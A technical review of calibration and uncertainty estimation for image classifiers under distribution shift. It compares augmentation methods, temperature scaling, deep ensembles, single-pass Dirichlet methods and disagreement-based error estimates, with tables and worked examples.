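AugMix weakened out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on CIFAR-10 but strengthened it on CIFAR-100, so there is no fixed trade-off between fewer errors and better detection. Mixup weakened detection on both datasets. Outlier Exposure gave the best detection but hardly changed the corruption error.

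PixMix, the method Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues propose, did well on both measures. It blends each training photograph up to four times with an altered copy of itself or with a picture from a separate collection, and keeps the photograph's label. The collection holds 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images generated to strongly activate particular units of a network. The researchers argue that these pictures, unlike random noise, have organized structure such as contours and junctions. Training with them may therefore make a network less likely to mistake mere structure for a known object, though the table alone cannot confirm that explanation.

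### Correcting confidence after training

Corrupted images can also help make a trained network's confidence more accurate without retraining it. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number T before the softmax and leaves the predicted class unchanged. With T = 2, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Engineers choose T to minimize the log loss on labelled images held out from training. A value chosen on clean images is usually too small for corrupted ones, because networks are more overconfident on them.

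Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, choose the temperature according to how shifted the new images appear to be:

1. They set aside 5,000 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. They make five more versions of this set by pixelating the images at five severities.
3. They use the labels to find the best temperature for each of the six sets.
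4. When a batch of unlabelled images arrives, they compute the network's average top probability on it.
5. They find the set with the closest average and apply its temperature to the batch.

For example, if a foggy batch has an average confidence of 0.72 and the closest set is severity-three pixelation, at 0.70, the batch gets that set's temperature. Fog and pixelation look very different, so the method depends on sets with the same average confidence needing about the same correction. A simpler variant fits one temperature to all six sets together and uses it for every batch.

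Salvador and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, excluding pixelation, which they had used for calibration, and brightness, contrast and saturation, which had appeared in training. The adaptive method had a lower average ECE than ordinary temperature scaling, with the largest gain at high severities. The pooled variant also improved calibration at high severities but worsened it at low ones. Using a corruption other than pixelation for the calibration sets made little difference, and a random sample of 100 images was enough to estimate a batch's average confidence.

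Results on shifts that are not corruptions were mixed. The table gives the ECE:

| New images | No correction | Ordinary temperature | Adaptive | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 8.8% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) | 22.3% | 16.1% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Office-Home (average of 12 changes of image style) | 14.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 12.5% |

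The adaptive method reduced the error on sketches by a third compared with ordinary temperature scaling, but on Office-Home it was slightly worse than no correction. The Office-Home networks had also trained on unlabelled images in the new style, which tends to raise accuracy but worsen calibration, so they could be more confident about the new images than their accuracy justified. When the style changed from artworks to clip art, the adaptive method's ECE was 28.08%, the same as with ordinary temperature scaling, which suggests that it had matched the clip art to the uncorrupted calibration set.

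Mixed batches pose a further problem. If half the images were taken in fog and half in sunshine, the batch's average confidence falls between those of the two groups, and every image gets the same intermediate temperature.

### Adversarial and random noise in ensembles

The optional step in the original deep-ensemble recipe was a mild form of adversarial training. For each training image x, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues computed

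x′ = x + ε sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

with ε set to 1% of the range of pixel values. Each member then trained on both x and x′ with the same label. The aim was to make the output change smoothly around each training image.

As a control, they also trained ensembles with random signs in place of the gradient's signs, but the adversarial version gave better results on MNIST's handwritten digits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose that increasing any one pixel by a small amount ε changes the loss by gε or −gε, depending on the pixel. The adversarial step changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, for a total rise of about 784gε. With random signs, most of the changes cancel. The typical total change is only √784 gε = 28gε, and the loss is as likely to fall as to rise. Random noise of the same size therefore seldom produces images on which the network's answer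 is easily changed.

The benefit was smaller on SVHN's house numbers. Adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and the effect shrank as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may hardly move the boundary between classes that are already well separated, but they did not establish this. Averaging several networks may also provide some of the same smoothing.

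Keeping the labels did not make these ensembles more confident about unknown objects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the digit networks on letters, and predictive entropy rose slightly faster with ensemble size when the members had trained on adversarial images.

### When two remedies cause underconfidence

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) found that using ensembling and augmentation together can make predictions underconfident, although each method reduces overconfidence on its own.

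The reason lies partly in averaging, which lowers confidence when the members differ and usually raises accuracy. Suppose ordinary members have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. If ensembling changes these to 0.92 and 0.92, the overconfidence is gone. Now suppose that Mixup has already brought the members to a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.91. Ensembling might then give 0.84 and 0.93, which triples the underconfidence from 0.03 to 0.09. (These numbers are invented.)

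Wen and colleagues trace the problem to soft labels, targets that spread probability over several classes. Mixup produces them by blending labels. The team saw the same effect with label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the target probability from the right class to the others.

Their remedy, CAMixup, applies Mixup only to classes where the network is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy and average confidence for each class on held-out images. If accuracy exceeds confidence, it turns Mixup off for that class until the next check. On CIFAR-10, Mixup stayed on for more than 80% of the passes for difficult classes such as cats and dogs, and for less than 10% for easy classes such as cars and ships.

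The table shows results for deep ensembles of four networks:

| Members' training | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ECE, clean | CIFAR-10: ECE, corrupted | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ECE, clean | CIFAR-100: ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.7% | 0.8% | 9.8% | 82.7% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 83.9% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| CAMixup | 97.0% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 83.7% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
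| AugMix | 97.4% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Mixup made the ensemble less confident, which raised its clean ECE about eightfold on CIFAR-10 but lowered its ECE on corrupted images, where it would otherwise have been overconfident. CAMixup removed most of the increase in clean ECE on CIFAR-10, but the ensemble was still less well calibrated on clean images than with standard training. CAMixup worked better with BatchEnsemble, whose clean ECE was 1.8% with standard training, 6.4% with Mixup and 1.2% with CAMixup. On ImageNet, Mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, so there was little to correct.

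Wen and colleagues conclude that AugMix, which preserves labels, combines with ensembles without this problem. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but on CIFAR-100 the deep ensemble's clean ECE rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with AugMix. Soft labels cannot explain that increase, but if AugMix had already calibrated the members well, averaging their predictions could alone have made the ensemble underconfident. Label-preserving corruption therefore reduces the risk, but engineers still need to check the calibration of both the finished ensemble and its members.

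Another option is to corrupt each ensemble member's training images by a different amount. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, trained the four members of a BatchEnsemble with AugMix at severities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and compared this with training all four at severity 3. Varying the severity lowered the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 10.7% to 10.2%, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 4.39% to 4.30%. Error rates showed no clear trend. These gains are small, and BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network in 2026 tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, which raises doubts about how much its members can differ.

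Stickland and Murray also found that leaving one training image in eight unaltered lowered the ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 5.1% to 4.5%, while raising the error on corrupted ones only from 33.7% to 34.0%.

These experiments used artificial corruptions and networks trained from scratch. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also covers natural shifts in several imaging domains and classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models. It combines five calibration methods used during training with ten applied afterwards, and examines how calibrating individual ensemble members interacts with calibrating the whole ensemble. Testing methods together can reveal conflicts, like the one between Mixup and ensembling, that testing each one alone would miss.

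### Cross-domain ensembles

Members that all receive the same corrupted photograph may all fail in the same way, so Yeo and colleagues give each member a different version of it. One member uses the original colour image. The other seven use versions that a simple program computes: two kinds of edge map, a greyscale image, an embossed image, a blurred image that keeps only coarse structure, a sharpened image and a wavelet transform, which separates detail by scale. An edge map changes little when the picture gets darker, and blurring removes much of the pixel noise, so a given corruption is unlikely to affect all eight members equally.

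The main tasks were to estimate three properties at every pixel of an indoor scene: depth, the direction each surface faces, and the shading under a new light. Each member outputs an estimate ẑ and a number s that expresses its uncertainty. For a true value z, the training loss is

loss = e^(−s) |ẑ − z| + s

Like the loss that deep ensembles use for numerical answers, this loss moves the predicted uncertainty (here e^s) towards the typical error size, but only on the kind of images the member trains on. Yeo and colleagues found that on images with strong speckle noise, the estimates became visibly worse while the predicted uncertainty hardly rose.

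They corrected this with a second stage called sigma training, whose loss has three terms. The first keeps the original loss on clean images so that the network does not forget them. The second holds the estimates on distorted images close to what they were before this stage. The third moves the predicted uncertainty on those images towards the actual error. The distortions were Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. Like other label-preserving methods, sigma training uses the correct answer, but it trains the network to predict the size of its error rather than to remove it. Unlike the method of Hafner and colleagues, it does not train the network to give the same high uncertainty on every noisy image.

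The ensemble then merges the estimates pixel by pixel, weighting each one by e^(−2s) so more uncertain estimates have less influence. If one member estimates 40 metres with e^s = 1 and another estimates 52 metres with e^s = 3, their weights are 1 and 1/9. The merged estimate is 41.2 metres, compared with 46 metres for a plain average.

Yeo and colleagues tested the cross-domain ensemble on 11 distortions that they had not used in sigma training. Its merged estimates had lower average errors than a single network or a deep ensemble of the same size on all three tasks. Its uncertainty also tracked its errors more closely. In the shading task, the deep ensemble's uncertainty stopped rising at about 0.15 even as its errors kept growing, while the cross-domain ensemble's uncertainty continued to rise. They left out fog, snow and frost because the scenes were indoors, so the tests provide little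 evidence about weather distortions.

The variety of inputs reduced errors independently of the uncertainty (sigma) training, since the cross-domain ensemble had lower errors than a deep ensemble both with and without it. The difference was larger under adversarial attacks, where a small change that misleads a network working from colours does not necessarily mislead one working from edges. Under the strongest attack on the shading task, the error (multiplied by 100) was 34.4 for a single network, 35.0 for the deep ensemble and 22.0 for the cross-domain ensemble.

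The approach also improved ImageNet classification, where Yeo and colleagues simply averaged the probabilities of eight ResNet-50 networks and used no sigma training. The corruption error in the table is relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, which counts as 100:

| Method | Error on clean images | Relative error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 21.5% | 70.4 |
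| Cross-domain ensemble | 21.6% | 67.9 |

All three were trained only on clean images, so the extra gain over the deep ensemble came from the processed inputs, not from training on corrupted images.

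## How well the scores pick out shifted images and wrong answers

By 2019 there were many methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, but Ovadia and colleagues knew of no large comparison of how these methods behave as images become less like the training data. They ran one, and its results became a standard argument for deep ensembles.

### The 2019 benchmark

They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet. They compared a single network, the same network after temperature scaling on clean images, Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes per image, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. On CIFAR-10 they also tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of one value. Variants that needed less computation applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

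Sixteen types of corruption at five severities gave 80 corrupted copies of each test set, and each copy gave one ECE per method. The table lists the median of the 80 values and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceed:

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
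| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration worsened with shift for every method, but least for the ensemble, whose lead comes from the harder test sets. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022 and the ensemble 0.031, so an engineer who expected only slight shifts would have had little reason to train ten networks.

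On ImageNet, dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better than the single network's did, with a lower ECE at every quartile. But its predictions were worse overall, with a median Brier score of 0.754 against 0.733, so ECE alone would make dropout look better than it was. The ensemble was ahead on both measures, with a median Brier score of 0.667. (These Brier scores are not divided by the number of classes.)

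Ensembles kept improving as they grew to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain. The methods ranked similarly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but quite differently on MNIST's handwritten digits, where variational inference handled shift best. Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to get working on ImageNet, so success on digits is a poor guide to larger problems.

Methods that were well calibrated on corrupted images also did not always respond most strongly to unknown objects. On images of house numbers, the single CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling had the highest entropy, ahead of the ensemble.

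### Could one better network do the same?

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors that make up each layer. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights. At medium and high severities, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the ordinary ones. This suggests the benefit comes from combining networks.

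Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing ensembles with a much wider range of single networks. They used 137 networks of 32 designs for CIFAR-10 and 78 networks for ImageNet, and plotted each network's error on ordinary test images against its error on shifted ones, which included newly collected photographs of the same classes and synthetic corruptions. The single networks lay close to a line, so a network's accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones.

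When error on shifted images is plotted against error on ordinary images, single networks fall along a line, and Abe and colleagues found that ensembles of four lay on the same line. The same was true for log loss and the Brier score, for ensembles that mixed different designs, and for ensembles that need less computation, such as BatchEnsemble. As an invented example, suppose single networks with 5% error on ordinary images have 17% on shifted ones, and better networks with 4% have 14%. An ensemble that lowers its members' ordinary error from 5% to 4% should then reach 14% under shift without any special protection. If disagreement between members gave it special protection, its error under shift would be below 14%.

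Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected in the same way. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the WideResNet each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

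The improvements from the ensemble and the larger network are bound to correlate somewhat, because both are measured against the same ResNet-18 and both have more room to improve on images it got badly wrong. But two ensembles of equal performance, or two equally good single networks, resembled each other about as much as the ensemble and the larger network did. The ensemble therefore seems to fix much the same mistakes as a larger network.

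The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on ordinary images. The wide networks in the 2019 control performed worse than the ensemble, so they show that widening a 20-layer ResNet is a poor way to improve it, but not that a single network as accurate as the ensemble would handle shift worse. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can be hard to train, and they still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a given model.

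It is less clear whether ensembles improve calibration under shift. Abe and colleagues found that a single network's ECE on ordinary images is a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones, so they could not draw a trend line. They instead used the square root of the average squared calibration gap. By that measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks that were equally well calibrated on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the single networks fell into two groups according to their design, one much better calibrated under shift than the other. The large ECE differences found in 2019 are therefore real for the ResNets in that test, but a different single network might have narrowed them.

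An ensemble is still the simplest upgrade for an engineer who already has a good network and enough computation for four more. The argument against ensembles applies to someone who could use the same computation for one stronger network.

### Does disagreement add information?

An ensemble can be better than its members even if disagreement is a poor warning score. Abe and colleagues examined this by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into the summed variance and the members' average uncertainty, just as predictive entropy splits into mutual information and average member entropy.

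As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, shifted and ordinary images had almost the same variance. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or were not statistically significant. If disagreement carried information about shift beyond the average uncertainty, the shifted images would still have had a higher variance in this comparison.

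Shifted images thus produced more disagreement mainly because more of them made each network individually uncertain. This is compatible with the tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, in which average disagreement rose with shift, because a score can rise with shift and still add little information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

The shifted images in that analysis all belonged to known classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022) asked the same question about OOD inputs in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of ImageNet's classes and tested them on nine sets of other images, including nature photographs from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and noise. One set, Near-ImageNet-200, contains ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones.

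| Score | Networks | AUROC, average of nine sets | FPR95, average of nine sets | AUROC, Near-ImageNet-200 | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 | 0.845 | 66.6% | 0.776 | 0.884 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 5 | 0.867 | 63.5% | 0.793 | 0.900 |
| Predictive entropy | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% | 0.797 | 0.911 |
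| Average member entropy | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Average energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% | 0.776 | 0.924 |

Mutual information had the lowest average AUROC in the table, below even the maximum softmax probability of one network. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 90%, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. Predictive entropy did well, but the average entropy of the ensemble's members did equally well without using disagreement.

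The reason lies in the formula. Mutual information is high only when the members are confident and contradict each other. Many of the OOD images made every member uncertain, which leaves little room for contradiction. An invented example with two classes shows how this can reverse the ranking:

| Image | Members' probabilities for "truck" | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
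| Unknown object | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |
| Ordinary truck | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.248 | 0.081 |

Predictive entropy correctly gives the unknown object a higher uncertainty score than the truck, but mutual information scores the truck higher because one ensemble member's prediction for it is less confident than the others'.

Mutual information gave the best result on one set, ImageNet-O, which consists of images chosen because a trained ResNet classifies them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such images also make the ensemble's members individually confident, so that they can contradict each other. If so, disagreement is most useful when the members' own uncertainty is too low to flag an image. Even then, it is not reliable, because all members may be confident of the same wrong class.

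To explain why ensembles detect unknown objects better than single networks, Xia and Bouganis treat each member as a detector with its own misses and false alarms. If one network gives a moose a low entropy and four others give it a high one, the average is still high. Differences between the members make this average a better warning score, even though the size of those differences is a poor one. They prove that a detector built from the averaged score has a log loss no higher than the average log loss of the individual detectors. The proof does not cover AUROC, but the AUROC values in the table follow the same pattern.

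This explanation implies that any good single-network score should improve when averaged over an ensemble. Averaging did improve the energy score, raising its average AUROC from 0.886 to 0.902, the highest in the comparison. On the similar ImageNet classes, however, the ensemble's predictive entropy did better than its average energy, with 0.797 against 0.776. All these results come from one network design, so the ranking of scores could differ for other designs.

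### Errors and unknown objects need separate tests

Several methods from 2026 were designed to estimate an ensemble's uncertainty from a single pass through one network. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class, and these numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the total α₀, and a larger total means the distribution is more concentrated around the predicted probabilities.

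For three classes, the values 20, 4 and 4 give probabilities of 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. The values 7.5, 1.5 and 1.5 give the same probabilities, but their total, α₀, is 10.5 instead of 28. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) uses K/α₀ as the warning score, where K is the number of classes. The score is 0.11 for the first set of values and 0.29 for the second, so it can mark an image as unfamiliar even when the class probabilities don't change. Whether it does so depends on training, because the training images come with class labels but not correct values of α₀.

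Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, use a separate Dirichlet distribution for each class and let the network weight them for each image. Their score is the variance of the resulting mixture, which includes the differences between the class-specific distributions. This is a kind of disagreement inside one network. They compared their method, MoDEX, with a deep ensemble of five on CIFAR-10:

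| Measure | Deep ensemble of five | MoDEX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.55% | 92.46% |
| AUPR, right and wrong answers | 99.32 | 99.18 |
| AUPR, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 84.77 | 91.58 |
| AUPR, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 89.15 | 89.28 |
| Time per batch of 64 images | 34.9 ms | 13.9 ms |

AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, here multiplied by 100. Precision is the share of selected images that are targets, and recall is the share of targets that are selected. Both papers count correct answers and normal images as the targets, so AUPR is higher when they have low uncertainty.

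Unlike AUROC, AUPR has a chance level that depends on how common the targets are. At 92.55% accuracy, a random ranking of right and wrong answers would already score about 92.6. Chance is about 28 when CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are paired with SVHN's 26,032, and 50 when they are paired with CIFAR-100's 10,000. The error-detection score of 99.32 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its lead over 99.18 is tiny. The gap on SVHN is much larger, at almost seven points, and an engineer who chose a method by its error detection would have missed it.

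Ni and colleagues made a similar comparison and also trained an ensemble whose members use their single-pass method, DAPPr. The table gives the AUPR. The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a set with 200 species:

| Training images | Task | DAPPr | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of DAPPr networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Right and wrong answers | 99.23 | 99.49 | 99.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.72 | 86.90 | 94.73 |
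| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | 89.92 | 91.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Right and wrong answers | 94.39 | 94.89 | 95.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73.32 | 75.09 | 74.31 |
| Birds | Right and wrong answers | 88.22 | 85.12 | 91.37 |
| Birds | Textures | 67.77 | 71.30 | 72.16 |
| Birds | Places365 scenes | 59.39 | 47.18 | 69.26 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was slightly better than DAPPr at detecting errors but much worse at detecting house numbers, which matches the results of Yoon and Kim. This pattern did not hold on every dataset. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the ordinary ensemble was also better at detecting house numbers, and with birds it was worse at separating right from wrong answers. Combining the two approaches gave the best result in seven of the eight rows, so single-pass methods can complement ensembles as well as replace them.

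The ordinary ensemble classified 75.5% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly and DAPPr 70.9%, which complicates the comparison of error detection. The AUPR expected by chance rises with accuracy, so the ensemble's half-point lead does not show that it ranks its own mistakes better.

The choice of score may also have put the ensembles at a disadvantage. For the bird photographs, Ni and colleagues used mutual information to detect unknown images with the ordinary ensemble of ten, but it was the weakest ensemble score in Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet test. Predictive entropy or average energy might have narrowed the gap on scenes. Papers that claim a new method beats ensembles at OOD detection therefore need to state which score the ensemble used.

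### Pretrained models

The networks in these comparisons learned from random starting weights. Ni and colleagues also tested a pretrained model on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The model was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. They froze it and trained two extra layers and an output layer on its features. DAPPr had the best accuracy, error detection and OOD detection among the single-pass methods they compared. They could not compare two competing methods because training them produced invalid numbers.

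For ensembles of pretrained models, Ni and colleagues provide a warning from language rather than vision. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on one set of multiple-choice questions and tried to detect questions from three other sets:

| Method | ECE | AUROC, ARC-Challenge | AUROC, ARC-Easy | AUROC, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 11.3% | 0.604 | 0.533 | 0.637 |
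| Ensemble | 8.9% | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.638 |
| DAPPr | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.902 |

Ensembling improved calibration but hardly changed detection. One would expect this if models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too similar, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues found for image networks. But results on questions may not apply to photographs, and the "unknown" questions in this test still have correct answers.

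Error detection with pretrained vision models looks more promising, based on Zhou and colleagues' pairs of large and small models. Again, this is evidence for averaging, not for using disagreement as a score.

### Mild corruption is hard to detect

House numbers and bird photographs are easy to tell apart by eye. A slightly blurred photograph is much closer to a clean one, and the scores reflect this. Yoon and Kim and Ni and colleagues tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 separate clean test images from the versions in CIFAR-10-C, using 19 types of corruption. The table gives the AUPR, for which chance is 50:

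| Severity | Maximum softmax probability | DAPPr | MoDEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| 2 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 80.6 |

At severity 1, the best of these methods scored less than three points above the softmax baseline and less than nine points above chance. MoDEX ranked images by epistemic uncertainty and DAPPr by aleatoric uncertainty, but their results were almost the same.

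MoDEX's AUROC rose from 0.594 at severity 1 to 0.799 at severity 5. As a rough estimate, if the scores of clean and corrupted images followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the corrupted images would also flag about 90% of the clean ones at severity 1 and about 68% at severity 5. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but an AUROC of 0.59 is too low for a usable single-image detector under any reasonable score distribution.

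This may not be a failure, because a network often classifies a slightly blurred truck correctly, and its confidence should then stay high. Someone who needs to know whether a lens is slightly dirty should measure that directly, for example with a classifier trained to recognise blur.

Neither of the two tables that break results down by severity includes a deep ensemble, so we can't tell from them whether disagreement would do better on mild corruption. Abe and colleagues found that disagreement on corrupted images largely followed the ensemble members' own uncertainty, which gives little reason to expect that it would.

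### Ranking images by the size of the error

AUROC and AUPR count every wrong answer equally. But a distance estimate that is off by 20 metres is worse than one that is off by 1 metre, and a classifier can give its wrong answer a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. Researchers therefore also use rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the images by uncertainty matches their order by actual loss. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means there is no monotonic trend between them.

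Disagreement has a limited connection to the size of the error. Abe and colleagues show that the summed variance equals the members' average Brier score minus the Brier score of the ensemble, again without dividing by the number of classes. It therefore measures how much averaging helps. Suppose three members give "truck" a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01, so the average is 0.598:

| Correct class | Members' average Brier score | Ensemble's Brier score | Difference |
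|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.784 | 0.323 | 0.461 |
| Car | 1.176 | 0.715 | 0.461 |

The variance is 0.461 in both cases, but the ensemble's error is more than twice as large when the object is a car. Over many images, errors still tend to be larger when variance is high, because members that give different answers cannot all be right.

Even an ideal score would not reach a rank correlation of 1 on ambiguous images. If a grey shape has a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian and a 0.4 probability of being a signpost, the best possible prediction has a log loss of 0.51 when it is a pedestrian and 0.92 when it is a signpost. No score can predict which it will be. A modest rank correlation may therefore reflect ambiguous data as well as a poor score, and values from different datasets are hard to compare.

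In direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), engineers train a second model, the error predictor, to estimate the main network's loss on each input. They then subtract an estimate of the loss that ambiguity alone would cause. If the predicted loss is 0.9 and ambiguity accounts for 0.6, the epistemic part is 0.3. Sigma training, which Yeo and colleagues used for their cross-domain ensemble, also teaches a network to predict its errors, but it does not subtract the part due to ambiguity.

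An error predictor can in principle detect mistakes that all the members of an ensemble share. If the members classify cars on motorways as trucks, labelled examples of that mistake can train the predictor to output a high loss for similar images, even when the members agree. The examples must come from images that the main network did not train on, because its loss on its own training images is misleadingly low.

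The error predictor is also a learned model, so distribution shift can affect it too. Training it only on mistakes from clear days provides no direct evidence about mistakes in fog. Engineers can give it inputs that may generalize better to new conditions, such as the ensemble's variance or an estimate of how unusual the image is. The predictor then uses disagreement as one of several inputs and learns from labelled errors how much weight to give it.

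## Estimating the error rate on unlabelled images

A fleet of cars can collect 10,000 foggy images in a morning, but someone has to label them before an engineer can count the network's errors. Without labels, the engineer can sometimes estimate the error rate from how often separately trained networks disagree. This estimate applies to the whole batch. It does not identify which images the network got wrong or determine when a batch should trigger an alarm.

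### Why disagreement can equal error

The disagreement rate of two networks is the share of images on which their top classes differ. If each network is wrong on 10% of images, they never disagree when their mistakes are identical, and they disagree on 20% of images when they are never wrong on the same one. In general, two networks with error rate e can disagree on anything from 0 to 2e of the images, so there is no obvious reason why we should be able to estimate e from the disagreement rate.

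The rate at which two networks disagree is often close to their error rate, e. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate sets of images. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the two rates remain close even when both networks train on the same images, which one would expect to make them agree much more.

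Researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, varying settings such as width, depth and batch size. For each setting they trained two copies that differed in their starting weights, the order of the images, the training images, or both the training images and starting weights. They compared how often the two copies disagreed on test images with how often one copy was wrong. When the copies had trained on different images, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate. When they had trained on the same images, as in a deep ensemble, it was 1 to 1.3 times. A disagreement rate of 10% between two members of a deep ensemble would therefore suggest that each is wrong on 10% to 13% of images.

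Nakkiran and Bansal found many images on which disagreement was higher than error and many on which it was lower, so the two match only on average. This contradicts a simple explanation for the match, that every image is either easy, so that all networks get it right, or so hard that they all guess at random. Disagreement would then equal error on every image, because with ten classes two random guesses differ 90% of the time and a random guess is wrong 90% of the time.

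Jiang and colleagues proved that they must cancel if the ensemble is calibrated. The two-class case shows why. Suppose each member of a very large ensemble votes "car" or "truck". If the ensemble is calibrated, then 80% of all the images on which 80% of the members vote "truck" do show trucks.

Now pick two members at random. They disagree if one votes "truck" and the other "car", in either order:

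disagreement = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

A single random member is wrong if the image shows a truck and it votes "car", or the reverse:

error = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The results match because the true labels split in the same proportions as the votes, so comparing a member with the truth is like comparing it with another member. The same argument works for any other split of the votes, and every test set consists of groups of images that share a split.

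This is the error rate of a single ensemble member. The majority vote is wrong on only 20% of these images, so an engineer who deploys the whole ensemble should expect an error rate below the disagreement rate.

Suppose that in fog the members still vote 80/20 on a group of images, but only 60% of the images show trucks. Then

error = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

The disagreement depends only on the votes, so it is still 0.32. More generally, if a share q of the members vote "truck" and a share r of the images show trucks,

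error − disagreement = (q − r)(2q − 1)

When most members vote "truck" and q is larger than r, the ensemble is overconfident and the estimate is too low. Overconfidence is also the usual fault under distribution shift.

With more than two classes, the proof needs calibration only on average over the classes. Jiang and colleagues define a calibration error for this case and prove that the gap between expected error and expected disagreement cannot exceed it. They checked this with ensembles of 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

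| What differed between networks | Error | Disagreement | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
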